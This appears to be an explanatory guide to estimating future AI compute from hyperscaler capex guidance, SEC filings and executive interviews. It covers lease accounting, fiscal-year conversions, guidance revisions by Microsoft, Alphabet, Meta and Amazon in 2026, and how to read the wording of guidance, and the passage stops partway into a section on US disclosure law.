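# Using earnings guidance and executive interviews to forecast spending on AI compute

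## What companies say about AI spending and why forecasters use it

Earnings guidance and executive interviews are two of the main public sources for estimating how much computing power, or compute, the AI industry will have over the next one to three years. Guidance is a company's public statement of what it expects to spend or earn in a coming period. Executives usually give it with their quarterly results, either in a press release or on the earnings call, where they present the results and answer analysts' questions. AI forecasters mostly use the guidance on capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips rather than on running costs such as wages and electricity.

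Most spending on AI compute comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large data centres. They are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. All five are listed in the United States and must publish accounts every quarter, so a forecaster can cover the owners of most AI compute by reading five sets of accounts.

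### Why compute matters to AI forecasts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, lists compute, algorithmic techniques and data as the key inputs to frontier AI. It argues that compute can keep growing until about 2030, based partly on spending announcements of $65 billion from Meta and $500 billion from OpenAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of four to five times a year since 2010 in the compute used to train notable models, and calls this growth a major driver of better language models and image generators.

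How closely capability follows compute is less settled. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper shows that if spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms, growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, so a slowdown in compute growth would also slow growth in the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI systems would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the time horizon kept growing at its past rate.

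That result depends on an assumption that rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. Capex deserves less weight from readers who think such a singularity is likely, but other readers need to estimate how much hardware is coming.

### Why forecasters have to infer it

Hyperscalers report capex every quarter, but Epoch AI notes that they do not break out how much goes to AI or to AI chips. A large minority of Amazon's capex goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. In a rare exception, Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, but it never confirmed whether it had done so.

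Direct counts of AI systems are also incomplete. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and the web for large AI systems, and they estimate that they found only 10–20% of existing capacity. Companies are often vague about the number and size of their largest systems because precise figures would help competitors. Spending data covers far more of the industry, but it takes more steps to estimate compute from it.

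Forecasters state that conclusion in one of two units. The first is the H100-equivalent, which is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100. That chip made up more than half of the capacity Pilz and colleagues had recorded by mid-2024. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its peak rate of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit has no standard definition. Pilz and colleagues use two versions in one paper and advise readers to take the figures as a general sense of scale.

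The other unit is the gigawatt of compute, which measures data-centre capacity by electrical power. The amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chips. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a gigawatt of H100s provides roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents, and a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200s provides about 1.2 million. OpenAI, the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in this unit, went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power use rose nine- or tenfold, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing grew about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. A company's figure may also refer either to the power that reaches the computers or to the power that the whole site draws, including cooling, which can be 10% to 70% higher.

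### From a statement to usable compute

Six stages separate an executive's statement from the compute an AI developer can use, and an estimate can go wrong at each one.

1. The statement. Two companies can mean different things by the same word, because capex is a managers' concept that accounting rules do not define, as Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, point out.
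2. Dollars spent. Companies overshoot or undershoot their own guidance, and some capacity never enters their capex at all: certain Oracle customers buy the chips themselves and hand them over for Oracle to run.
3. The share spent on AI hardware. Since companies do not publish it, the forecaster has to estimate it, and can easily count land or warehouses as computing power.
4. Chips and power. The same money buys very different amounts of compute depending on the chip and on the price the buyer negotiated.
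5. Capacity in service. A chip does no work until someone has installed it and connected the power, which on Epoch AI's assumption takes between half a quarter and two quarters from the date on which Nvidia books the sale.
6. Capacity available to a given developer. The owner is often not the user: OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with search, advertising and outside cloud customers.

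Errors multiply from one stage of the estimate to the next. If a forecaster takes the company's statement at face value and then overestimates by 20% at each of the five later stages, the final estimate will be about 2.5 times what it should be. In practice some errors cancel, but the final estimate is still very uncertain, even for past dates. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the compute that Google DeepMind was using in December 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

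### The sources, from filings to podcasts

Companies make public statements about spending through several channels, which differ in who speaks and how much the statements are checked. The table lists these channels from most to least formal.

| Source | Who speaks | What a forecaster can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory filings | The company, over its executives' signatures | Past capex, signed commitments, sometimes written guidance |
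| Prepared remarks on an earnings call | Usually the chief executive and the finance chief, from a script | Guidance and the reasons for it |
| Answers to analysts on the call | The same executives, unscripted | Clarifications, hints about later years |
| Investor days | A wider group of executives, presenting to shareholders and analysts | Targets several years out |
| Executive interviews | A chief executive or founder, with a journalist or podcast host | Long-range expectations, rough costs |
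| Analysts' interviews and reports | Outsiders at banks and research firms | Estimates of what companies do not disclose |

US public companies file an annual report (the 10-K) and quarterly reports (the 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and use a shorter form, the 8-K, for news such as an earnings release. According to Wachter and Wachter, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle all put numerical capex guidance into an 8-K. Microsoft gives its forward figures only on its earnings call, so a forecaster who reads only filings will miss guidance from one of the largest spenders.

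Filings are most useful for learning what a company has already promised to spend. A purchase commitment, which is a contractual promise to buy goods or services later, appears in the footnotes before any of it counts as capex. om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026) argues for reading those footnotes before the press release, citing Meta, whose contractual commitments rose by $107 billion in one quarter.

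Less formal statements can also be useful. Nvidia reported that hyperscalers made up slightly over 50% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. On the earnings call, its finance chief clarified that this meant the company's top five cloud and hyperscale customers, which helped Epoch AI work out whose purchases the percentage covered. Interviews fill other gaps. Wachter and Wachter needed a cost per gigawatt and cite an estimate of $10–15 billion that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. They also cite an academic calculation that runs as high as $40 billion, so relying on an interview remark can make a large difference to a forecast.

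Analysts' capex forecasts are not fully independent of what companies say. In July 2026 the financial data firm FactSet (2026) observed that analysts' capex estimates for the year were close to the companies' own guidance, and that analysts had repeatedly raised them in line with it. When consensus, the average of published analyst forecasts, agrees with guidance, it therefore gives a forecaster little additional evidence.

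### How researchers have used the figures

Academic and policy work already relies on these sources. In a June 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Wachter and Wachter start from the combined capex of the five hyperscalers, which was $155 billion in 2022 and $226 billion in 2024 and is forecast to be $755 billion in 2026. They ask how large a jump in AI productivity would make that much investment worthwhile. Using total spending of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027 and a starting stock of AI capital of $620 billion, they estimate that productivity would have to jump by a factor of about 2.7. Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 make up three quarters of that spending total.

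The paper describes all three totals as management disclosures, but its own notes show that this is not quite right for 2026. It estimates Microsoft's $175 billion from past quarters and analysts' readings of the company's calls, and part of Oracle's $65 billion is also an extrapolation. That leaves $515 billion, about two thirds of the total, as guidance that companies gave for the calendar year. The difference matters to anyone who cites the full $755 billion as company guidance, but it barely affects the paper's conclusion, since in its formula an error of $100 billion changes the factor of 2.7 by only about 0.09.

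*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI investment, automation and economic growth affect one another, needs a starting value for yearly investment in compute. Its developers chose $200 billion, based on a press report that major AI firms were spending around $50 billion a quarter in 2024. Users can set any value from $50 billion to $800 billion, which allows for an error of about a factor of four in either direction. The $200 billion looks very much like total capex, because Wachter and Wachter count $226 billion for five firms in that year, including Amazon's warehouses. If so, the default includes spending on things other than AI hardware, and the wide range has to account for the difference.

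Pilz and colleagues used announcements more loosely, to test whether their projection was plausible. Their trends imply that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain about $200 billion of hardware. They judged this feasible partly because Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending on AI infrastructure for 2025, Amazon's cloud division more than $100 billion, and OpenAI up to $500 billion over four years for its Stargate project. The comparison is generous to their projection, since Microsoft's $80 billion was for a year of construction worldwide and the $200 billion is for one machine. But the argument has held up, because the 2026 total for the five hyperscalers is more than three times the price of that machine. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses the same $80 billion to estimate, in several steps, that Microsoft would gain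 2.4 million H100-equivalents in one year.

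## Making the companies' spending figures comparable

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly scoreboard, puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion for July to September 2026. The four companies' figures do not measure the same thing. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes leases as well as purchases, while Alphabet's $51.4 billion includes only cash payments. A forecaster needs to know what each company counts before adding the figures together or comparing a company's spending with its guidance.

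### What each company means by capex

Most of the differences come from leases and from the timing of payments. Accounting rules treat a finance lease much like a purchase. When the lease starts, the company records an asset and a debt, although it has paid little cash. Timing matters because buyers often receive servers in one quarter and pay for them in the next.

Epoch AI found that the companies include different things in the spending figures they give on earnings calls. Microsoft counts new finance leases at their full value, along with equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta counts cash payments plus the principal it repays on its finance leases, so a leased building enters its capex gradually, as Meta pays for it. Alphabet and Oracle count only cash payments. Amazon also gives its guidance in cash. Fitzgerald quotes its executives saying on the October 2026 call that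 they still expected "2026 cash CapEx of approximately $220 billion".

Suppose that in one quarter a company receives $10 billion of servers and pays $8 billion of the bill. It also starts a finance lease on a building worth $3 billion and repays $0.1 billion of the lease principal.

| Definition | What it adds up | Capex for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Servers received, plus the full value of the lease | $13 billion |
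| Meta | Cash paid, plus principal repaid on the lease | $8.1 billion |
| Alphabet, Oracle, and Amazon's guidance | Cash paid | $8 billion |
| Epoch AI | Cash paid, plus the full value of the lease | $11 billion |

Mixing definitions can also distort estimates of a single company's spending. Fitzgerald puts Amazon's capex for July to September at $78.7 billion including finance leases, and the scoreboard's totals imply about $179 billion for the first nine months of the year. Subtracting that from the $220 billion of guidance leaves only about $41 billion for the last quarter, roughly half the previous quarter's spending. At least part of that apparent drop is an error, because the guidance excludes the leases that the nine-month figure includes.

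### Rebuilding the figures from filings

To make the figures comparable, Epoch AI calculates its own from the companies' 10-Q and 10-K filings instead of using the ones from the calls. Companies label each number in these filings with a machine-readable XBRL tag, so a program can pull the same item from every company's accounts. Epoch AI adds cash payments for property and equipment to the value of newly obtained finance leases.

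| Company | Tag for cash payments | Tags for new finance leases |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alphabet | `PaymentsToAcquirePropertyPlantAndEquipment` | `RightOfUseAssetObtainedInExchangeForFinanceLeaseLiability` |
| Amazon | `PaymentsToAcquireProductiveAssets` | `RightOfUseAssetObtainedInExchangeForFinanceLeaseLiability` |
| Meta | `PaymentsToAcquirePropertyPlantAndEquipment` | Change in `FinanceLeaseRightOfUseAssetBeforeAccumulatedAmortization` |
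| Oracle | `PaymentsToAcquirePropertyPlantAndEquipment` | `FinanceLeaseRightOfUseAsset` with `FinanceLeaseRightOfUseAssetAmortization` |

The lease column is less reliable than the cash column because Meta and Oracle do not tag new finance leases directly. For Meta, Epoch AI counts the quarterly increase in the total value of assets held under finance leases, before depreciation, as new leases. If an old lease ends in the same quarter, its value drops out of the total, so this method underestimates new leases.

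Oracle reports its lease balance after write-downs, so the amount written down during the period has to be added to the change in the balance. For example, if the balance rose from $5 billion to $6 billion while Oracle wrote down $0.5 billion, new leases came to about $1.5 billion. Epoch AI calls its method for these companies an imperfect approximation that may understate new leases. Alphabet did not use the lease tag before 2024, but it described its finance lease costs as not material in its annual report for 2023, so the gap in the early data should be small.

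A 10-Q may give a cash-flow item for the three months alone, for the fiscal year to date, or for both. Epoch AI uses the three-month figure if there is one and otherwise subtracts the previous year-to-date total from the current one. For example, Alphabet's capex was $131.95 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $80.59 billion in the first six, which leaves $51.36 billion for July to September. Companies don't file a 10-Q for the fourth quarter, so Epoch AI always calculates that quarter by subtracting the first three quarters from the annual total in the 10-K.

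The last step is to convert fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its *FY27 Q1* earnings release covers the quarter ended 30 September 2026. Its quarters match calendar quarters and only need to be renamed. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so its quarters don't match. Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most, so September to November 2025 becomes the fourth quarter of 2025. Oracle's figures therefore cover a period one month earlier than the calendar quarter. If spending grows at around 70% a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for the group, a one-month shift changes the figures by about 4.5%, or about $3 billion on Oracle's yearly total of roughly $65 billion.

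Confusing fiscal and calendar years causes a much larger error. At the same growth rate, a twelve-month total that starts six months later is about 30% larger. One FactSet article puts spending by the same five companies at more than $690 billion across their 2026 fiscal years and close to $800 billion for calendar 2026. The lower figure is cash capex, and for Microsoft and Oracle it includes spending from about half of 2025. The higher one is based on guidance and includes finance leases and customers' prepayments. Both figures are reasonable, and the gap of roughly $110 billion comes from these differences in dates and definitions, not from a disagreement about how much the companies will build.

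Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts the companies' capital spending at nearly half a trillion dollars for 2025. Epoch AI's series understates their investment in capacity because it leaves out operating leases, which accounting rules treat as rent. Including these leases is less standard, and the data on them are less detailed. The omission became a bigger problem in July 2026, when Microsoft changed an accounting assumption in a way that turns many of its future finance leases into operating leases.

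### When to leave leases out

Cash capex alone is the right measure for questions about money, such as whether a company can pay for its plans. The hyperscalers define free cash flow as cash from operations minus cash capex, and Epoch AI excludes leases when it compares cash coming in with cash going out. On its July 2026 call, Microsoft (2026) reported $55.4 billion of cash from operations for April to June, $35.8 billion of cash paid for property and equipment, and the difference, $19.6 billion, as free cash flow. Subtracting its headline capex of $41 billion instead would give $14.4 billion, more than a quarter too low.

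Estimates of how much capacity a company is adding need to include leases, since a leased data centre can hold as many chips as one the company built. This matters most for Microsoft, which according to FactSet relies on finance leases more than the other hyperscalers do. A comparison of cash spending alone understates Microsoft's expansion.

Leases affect estimates of spending on buildings more than estimates of spending on chips. Microsoft's finance leases in April to June were worth $5.6 billion, mainly for large data-centre sites. About a third of its $41 billion of capex, or nearly $14 billion, went on long-lived assets such as buildings, so leases made up roughly 40% of that spending. A forecaster who left out leases would badly underestimate Microsoft's spending on new sites but could still estimate its spending on servers fairly accurately.

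### A worked example: Microsoft, July to September 2026

Microsoft's headline capex for the quarter was $45.2 billion and its cash capex was $39.37 billion. Both figures appear in 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. The $5.83 billion between them has two parts:

headline capex = cash paid + new finance leases + change in equipment received but not yet paid for

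The last term is positive when Microsoft receives more than it pays for, and negative when it pays off earlier deliveries. Microsoft gave the other three numbers on its calls for the first two quarters of the year, so subtraction gives the last term for those quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Headline capex | Cash paid | New finance leases | Change in unpaid equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $31.9bn | $30.9bn | $4.7bn | −$3.7bn |
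| April–June | $41.0bn | $35.8bn | $5.6bn | −$0.4bn |
| July–September | $45.2bn | $39.4bn | $5.8bn for leases and unpaid equipment together | |

In January to March the headline and cash figures were only $1 billion apart. Microsoft explained that the timing of payments had partly offset its leases, as it paid $3.7 billion more than the value of the goods it received. Epoch AI's measure, which adds new leases to cash spending, comes to $35.6 billion for the quarter, 12% above Microsoft's own figure. The two measures should converge over a longer period because Microsoft eventually has to pay its bills, but Microsoft's is better for dating the arrival of servers within a year.

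The two totals for July to September do not show how the $5.8 billion divides between new finance leases and unpaid equipment. If Microsoft took on as many finance leases as in the previous quarter, unpaid equipment rose by only about $0.2 billion. If the accounting change had already cut new finance leases to, say, $2 billion, unpaid equipment rose by $3.8 billion. The split can be worked out from Microsoft's 10-Q, which gives the value of new finance leases under the lease tag in the table of tags above. Unpaid equipment can become large. *微软，开始收租了* (王, 2026), a reading of Microsoft's accounts, reports that what the company owed for equipment rose from $6.9 billion to $22.6 billion.

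The choice of figure also changes how the quarter compares with expectations. 凤凰网 reports that cash capex came in 14.3% below analysts' forecasts, which implies that they had expected about $45.9 billion. Comparing that forecast with the $45.2 billion headline would show a miss of less than 2%. The headline should be compared with Microsoft's own guidance for the quarter, which used the same definition. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) compares the $45.2 billion with that guidance of more than $50 billion.

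### Why Microsoft's 2026 guidance is $190, $175 or $170 billion

Microsoft gave all three figures, one after another, for calendar 2026. Press reports and forecasts quote all of them, sometimes as if they were competing estimates.

On 29 April 2026, Microsoft said it expected to invest roughly $190 billion in the calendar year, including about $25 billion from higher component prices.

On 29 July the figure became approximately $175 billion because of an accounting change. From the start of its fiscal year on 1 July, Microsoft began assuming that its data centres and offices would last 25 years instead of 15, which affects how it classifies leases. Under US accounting rules, one test for a finance lease is whether it runs for the major part of the building's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life,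 so the longer assumption can turn a finance lease into an operating lease. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, explained on the call that finance leases count as capex and operating leases do not. Apart from this effect, Microsoft said, "our calendar year 2026 CapEx investment expectations remain unchanged".

The reduction to about $170 billion on 28 October was a small but real revision. Fitzgerald attributes it to late deliveries of capacity from third parties. According to 凤凰网, Hood said that some of this capacity had slipped to the second half. She must have meant the second half of Microsoft's fiscal year, January to June 2027, because a delay within calendar 2026 would not have changed that year's total. The $5 billion cut is also about the size of the quarter's shortfall against guidance, which suggests late deliveries rather than a change of plan.

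| Date of call | Guidance for calendar 2026 | Reason for the change | On April's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | about $190bn | | $190bn |
| 29 July | about $175bn | Leases reclassified | $190bn |
| 28 October | about $170bn | Third-party capacity delayed | about $185bn |

On a constant definition, Microsoft cut its plans for the year by less than 3%, although the headline figure fell by about 10%. The last column assumes that the reclassification still removes $15 billion, as it did in July. The $185 billion figure is the better basis for calculating growth from 2025, because the 2025 figures include the kind of leases that Microsoft now excludes. Epoch AI's series needs the same correction, because it also excludes leases once Microsoft classifies them as operating leases.

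Some reports got both the reason and the period wrong. 金融界's *微软破局“AI烧钱恐慌”！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026) presented the July change as a $15 billion cut in guidance for fiscal 2027, and as a relief to investors worried about reckless spending. Microsoft's only guidance for fiscal 2027 had been that capex would grow. The quarterly figures confirm that the $170 billion was for calendar 2026. The first three quarters sum to $118.1 billion, and guidance of over $50 billion for the fourth brings the total to about $170 billion. If the $170 billion were for fiscal 2027, spending would have to fall below $38 billion a quarter in the first half of 2027, just when the delayed capacity is due to arrive.

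### Capacity that capex leaves out

In a joint venture, most of the cost of a data centre can fall outside the accounts of the company that will use it. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. According to Fitzgerald, Meta has committed to invest 20% of that cost, or $8.2 billion, and will then lease the sites, from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. The remaining $32.8 billion comes from others. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's own share would appear in its capex.

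Once the leases begin, if they are finance leases, the principal payments will enter Meta's capex gradually, while Epoch AI's method will add the full value at the start. If they are operating leases, neither measure will include them. A forecaster therefore has to add these sites separately, in the year they are due to open, and leave out any chips Meta buys for them, because its capex will already include those.

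Ordinary leases leave a similar gap. Microsoft's leases signed but not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to 王, with start dates as late as fiscal 2031. For the five hyperscalers together, FactSet finds about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that are not yet on their balance sheets. These totals can't be added directly to a year's capex because they cover many years of rent (Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years) and some of the leases will enter capex later as finance leases. They are more useful as a sign of how much space the companies expect to occupy.

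Hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. If the contract is an operating lease or a service agreement, the hyperscaler's capex does not include the chips. But Microsoft's capex fell short in the autumn of 2026 because third parties delivered late, so at least some of what they supply must count as Microsoft's capex when it arrives, presumably as finance leases. The delay may be visible on the suppliers' side too. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) relays press reports that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI clouds, and notes that the neocloud IREN has moved a revenue target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027.

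### Counting the same chips twice

Adding neoclouds' spending to that of hyperscalers fills part of this gap, but it can count the same equipment twice, depending on how leases are classified. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips, which it reports as capex, and leases them to Microsoft. If the contract is a finance lease, Microsoft also reports up to $10 billion when the lease begins, so the sum can approach $20 billion. If it is an operating lease, Microsoft reports no capex for the chips, and the sum is correct.

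Double counting can also occur within one company's accounts. Meta's headline capex already includes repayments on finance leases, so adding the full value of new leases to it counts each leased asset once when the lease starts and again as Meta pays for it. Epoch AI avoids this by adding leases to the tagged cash figure, which excludes those repayments.

To make spending comparable between companies, a forecaster can count it either by who owns the equipment or by who uses it. Counting by owner means adding up the cash capex of everyone who buys equipment, including neoclouds and joint ventures, and ignoring leases. This suits an estimate of the world's total compute, but many of the owners are private and publish no accounts. Counting by user means taking a hyperscaler's cash capex, adding everything it rents, and subtracting what it rents out. The subtraction is becoming more important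 because, according to FactSet, SpaceX and, reportedly, Meta have moved to lease out their own data-centre capacity.

Epoch AI's measure counts what hyperscalers buy plus what they hold on finance leases. It avoids double counting as long as the forecaster leaves out spending by the hyperscalers' landlords. Oracle's work for OpenAI shows how one data centre can be counted several times. A property company may report the cost of the building, Oracle may report its lease on the building and the chips inside, and OpenAI may announce the value of the whole project.

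## Reading a guidance statement

On Amazon's October 2026 earnings call, executives said they "still" expected cash capex of approximately $220 billion in 2026, most of it for the cloud division AWS, and "meaningfully more" in 2027. "Still" means the figure has not changed since July, and "cash" means it excludes finance leases. "Approximately" introduces a single figure with no stated margin of error, and "meaningfully more" gives a direction for 2027 without an amount.

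A forecaster can break down any guidance statement by noting the period it covers, the definition of capex, whether the company gave a range, a single figure or a minimum, how strong the wording is, who was speaking, and whether they were reading from a script.

Reporting periods are easiest to confuse at Microsoft. In October, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said capex growth would accelerate in the second half of the year. She meant the fiscal year, so her remark covers only January to June 2027, as 钛媒体's Chinese news flash *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元* shows.

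A company may spend less than the floor it gives in its guidance. In April, Microsoft guided to "over $40 billion" for the next quarter and spent $41 billion, but in July it guided to over $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion. Ranges also need care, because they don't always narrow as the year goes on. Meta's range for 2026 narrowed from $20 billion in January to $10 billion in October. Alphabet's was $10 billion wide in both February and October, even though only one quarter's spending was left to forecast by then.

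Companies prepare their main figures in advance. Meta (2025) published its outlook in the results release, under the heading "CFO Outlook Commentary". Amazon first gave its 2026 figure in February, in a written quotation from its chief executive, Andy Jassy. Answers to analysts seldom change such a figure, but they can show what executives think might limit their spending. When an analyst asked in October about the capex needed for Amazon's growth, Jassy replied, "We can fund this plan". That is mild evidence that Amazon does not expect to run short of money, since almost any chief executive would say the same.

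### Guidance for 2026

The table shows how four companies' guidance for calendar 2026 changed during the year. The figures for Alphabet and Meta come from Fitzgerald's scoreboard, and Microsoft's first two come from its own calls.

| Company | First figure for 2026 | July | October | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $175–185bn (February) | $195–205bn | $195–205bn | +11% |
| Amazon | about $200bn (February) | about $220bn | about $220bn | +10% |
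| Meta | $115–135bn (January) | $130–145bn | $135–145bn | +12% |
| Microsoft | about $190bn (April) | about $175bn | about $170bn | −11%, or −3% on April's definition |

The companies' own plans rose by about 7% between their first guidance and October. That is roughly half the 14% increase implied by Fitzgerald's totals, which were "$640+ billion" in January and $720–740 billion in October. The January total includes Fitzgerald's estimate of $140 billion or more for Microsoft. If we replace that estimate with the $190 billion that Microsoft gave in April, and use Microsoft's April definition throughout, the midpoints add up to $695 billion at first and $745 billion in October. The rest of the apparent increase came from replacing Fitzgerald's low estimate with a company figure and from Microsoft's change of definition.

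### The remainder check

Late in the year, a forecaster can subtract what a company has already spent from its annual guidance. The difference is what the company must still spend to meet the guidance, and comparing it with spending in recent quarters shows how demanding the guidance is.

| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for 2026 | $195–205bn | $135–145bn |
| Spent January–September | $131.95bn | $85.83bn |
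| Left for October–December | $63–73bn | $49–59bn |
| Spent July–September | $51.4bn | $34.9bn |
| Increase needed on that quarter | 23–42% | 41–70% |

According to figures in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet's quarterly spending rose by 16%, 28%, 26% and 14% over the past four quarters. At the average of those rates, about 21%, Alphabet would spend $62 billion in the year's last quarter and finish at $194 billion, just below its guidance range. Even matching the highest of those rates, 28%, would bring the total only to about $198 billion. To reach the range's midpoint of $200 billion, spending would have to grow by 33%, faster than in any of those four quarters.

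Alphabet repeated its range four weeks into the quarter, when it already knew much of its delivery schedule. This is evidence beyond the trend, and it makes a large shortfall unlikely. A reasonable central estimate is about $196 billion instead of the midpoint, with a real chance that Alphabet ends slightly below $195 billion.

The gap between the trend and the guidance is larger for Meta. Its spending grew by 12% in July to September. Another 12% would give about $39 billion for the last quarter and $125 billion for the year, $10 billion below the bottom of the range. Meta has made a large enough jump before. Fitzgerald's figures imply that its spending rose from about $20 billion in the first quarter to $31 billion in the second. Meta also raised the bottom of its range in October, which it had no reason to do if it expected to miss. It probably knows of large bills due before the end of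 December. But if suppliers deliver or invoice a few weeks late, some of that spending will move into January, so the range isn't settled. A forecaster should start near the bottom of it, at about $135 billion, and allow a wider margin than for Alphabet.

The check works only if the spending and the guidance use the same definition, which rules out Amazon's spending figures that include leases.

Analysts sometimes do this check during the call. On Microsoft's April call, Karl Keirstead of the bank UBS calculated that the new guidance of $190 billion required about $120 billion in the second half of the year. He asked how confident Hood was of getting the components, and whether the plan involved "the greater use of partners". Hood replied that she felt "quite good" about working through the physical limits, but did not answer the question about partners. By October, Microsoft expected to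 spend about $112 billion in that half under its April definition, and the shortfall was due to late deliveries by third parties. This is only one case, but it suggests that it is useful to note which part of a question an executive leaves unanswered.

### What the words for 2027 commit a company to

None of the four companies had given a figure for 2027 by the end of October. Alphabet said it continued to expect capex to "increase significantly", and Amazon said "meaningfully more". The companies are committing to less than these phrases suggest, because spending at the end of 2026 will be well above the year's average. If Alphabet spends $63 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and the same in each quarter of 2027, it will spend $252 billion in 2027, 29% more than in 2026, and could truthfully call that a significant increase.

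Meta used stronger wording a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that the company expected "capital expenditures dollar growth" to be "notably larger in 2026 than 2025". This compares one year's increase with another's, so it sets a minimum for 2026 capex. Meta's capex was about $39 billion in 2024, and its guidance for 2025 was then $70–72 billion, an increase of about $32 billion. A larger increase in 2026 meant capex of at least $103 billion. The January guidance implied an increase of $44–64 billion, and the October guidance implied one of $64–74 billion. The increase therefore turned out to be about twice as large as the one in 2025, which the forecaster could not have known from the phrase "notably larger".

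Fitzgerald concludes from the October statements that the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. If they kept spending at the July-to-September rate, their 2027 total would be about $840 billion. To reach a trillion, their quarterly spending would have to average 19% above that rate, which is plausible if the last quarter of 2026 is as large as the guidance implies. But the conclusion is based on arithmetic and past growth, because the companies' statements are also consistent with a much lower total.

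### Four reasons why guidance changes

A $20 billion increase in guidance can mean more computing capacity, the same capacity at a higher price, or neither. A forecaster has to work out which before changing a compute forecast.

In October 2025, Meta raised the bottom of its 2025 spending range from $66 billion to $70 billion. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said in prepared remarks that "our compute needs have continued to expand meaningfully", even compared with the previous quarter, PPC Land reported. Her remark is good evidence of extra capacity because it refers to compute and not just to cost. Li was describing plans for 2026, and only two months of 2025 remained, so the remark supports raising an estimate for 2026 more than for 2025.

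**Higher prices.** Amazon raised its guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion in July 2026, the same increase as Alphabet's, but Jassy attributed it to higher memory costs, according to Fortune (2026). If memory costs account for the whole increase, Amazon will get no more machines than it planned to buy in February. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion, or 13%, of its $190 billion to higher component prices, and Hood told analysts she had given the number to help them judge volumes. Few companies separate price from volume this clearly, and a forecaster who ignores price increases will overestimate how much computing capacity the money buys.

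Microsoft's October cut to its 2026 capital spending forecast, from $175 billion to $170 billion, moved spending into 2027. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026) reports that suppliers had pushed some contracts for GPU computing capacity into the first half of 2027, and that the contracts may involve specialist cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. The forecaster should therefore move $5 billion from 2026 to 2027, which raises the growth rate both by lowering the 2026 figure and by raising the 2027 figure. For example, a forecast of $175 billion followed by $230 billion becomes $170 billion followed by $235 billion, and growth rises from 31% to 38% although Microsoft has ordered nothing new.

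Microsoft lowered its spending guidance from $190 billion to $175 billion in July only because it reclassified leases. Its statements about physical capacity help confirm this. In April it said it was on track to double its overall footprint in two years, and in July it repeated that it would roughly double its capacity over that period. Cancelling $15 billion of construction and equipment would have made that target hard to meet.

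A revision can combine several of these causes. The four companies' plans rose by a net $50 billion during 2026. Alphabet and Amazon each added $20 billion and Meta added $15 billion, while Microsoft postponed $5 billion. If Jassy's explanation of Amazon's increase is correct, at most the $35 billion added by Alphabet and Meta could represent new orders. Those two companies also buy memory, so some of their increase probably reflects higher prices too.

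### US disclosure law

Executives word their guidance with two sets of US rules in mind. One is the safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records Alphabet's head of investor relations offering to "quickly cover the safe harbor" at the start of the company's October 2025 call.

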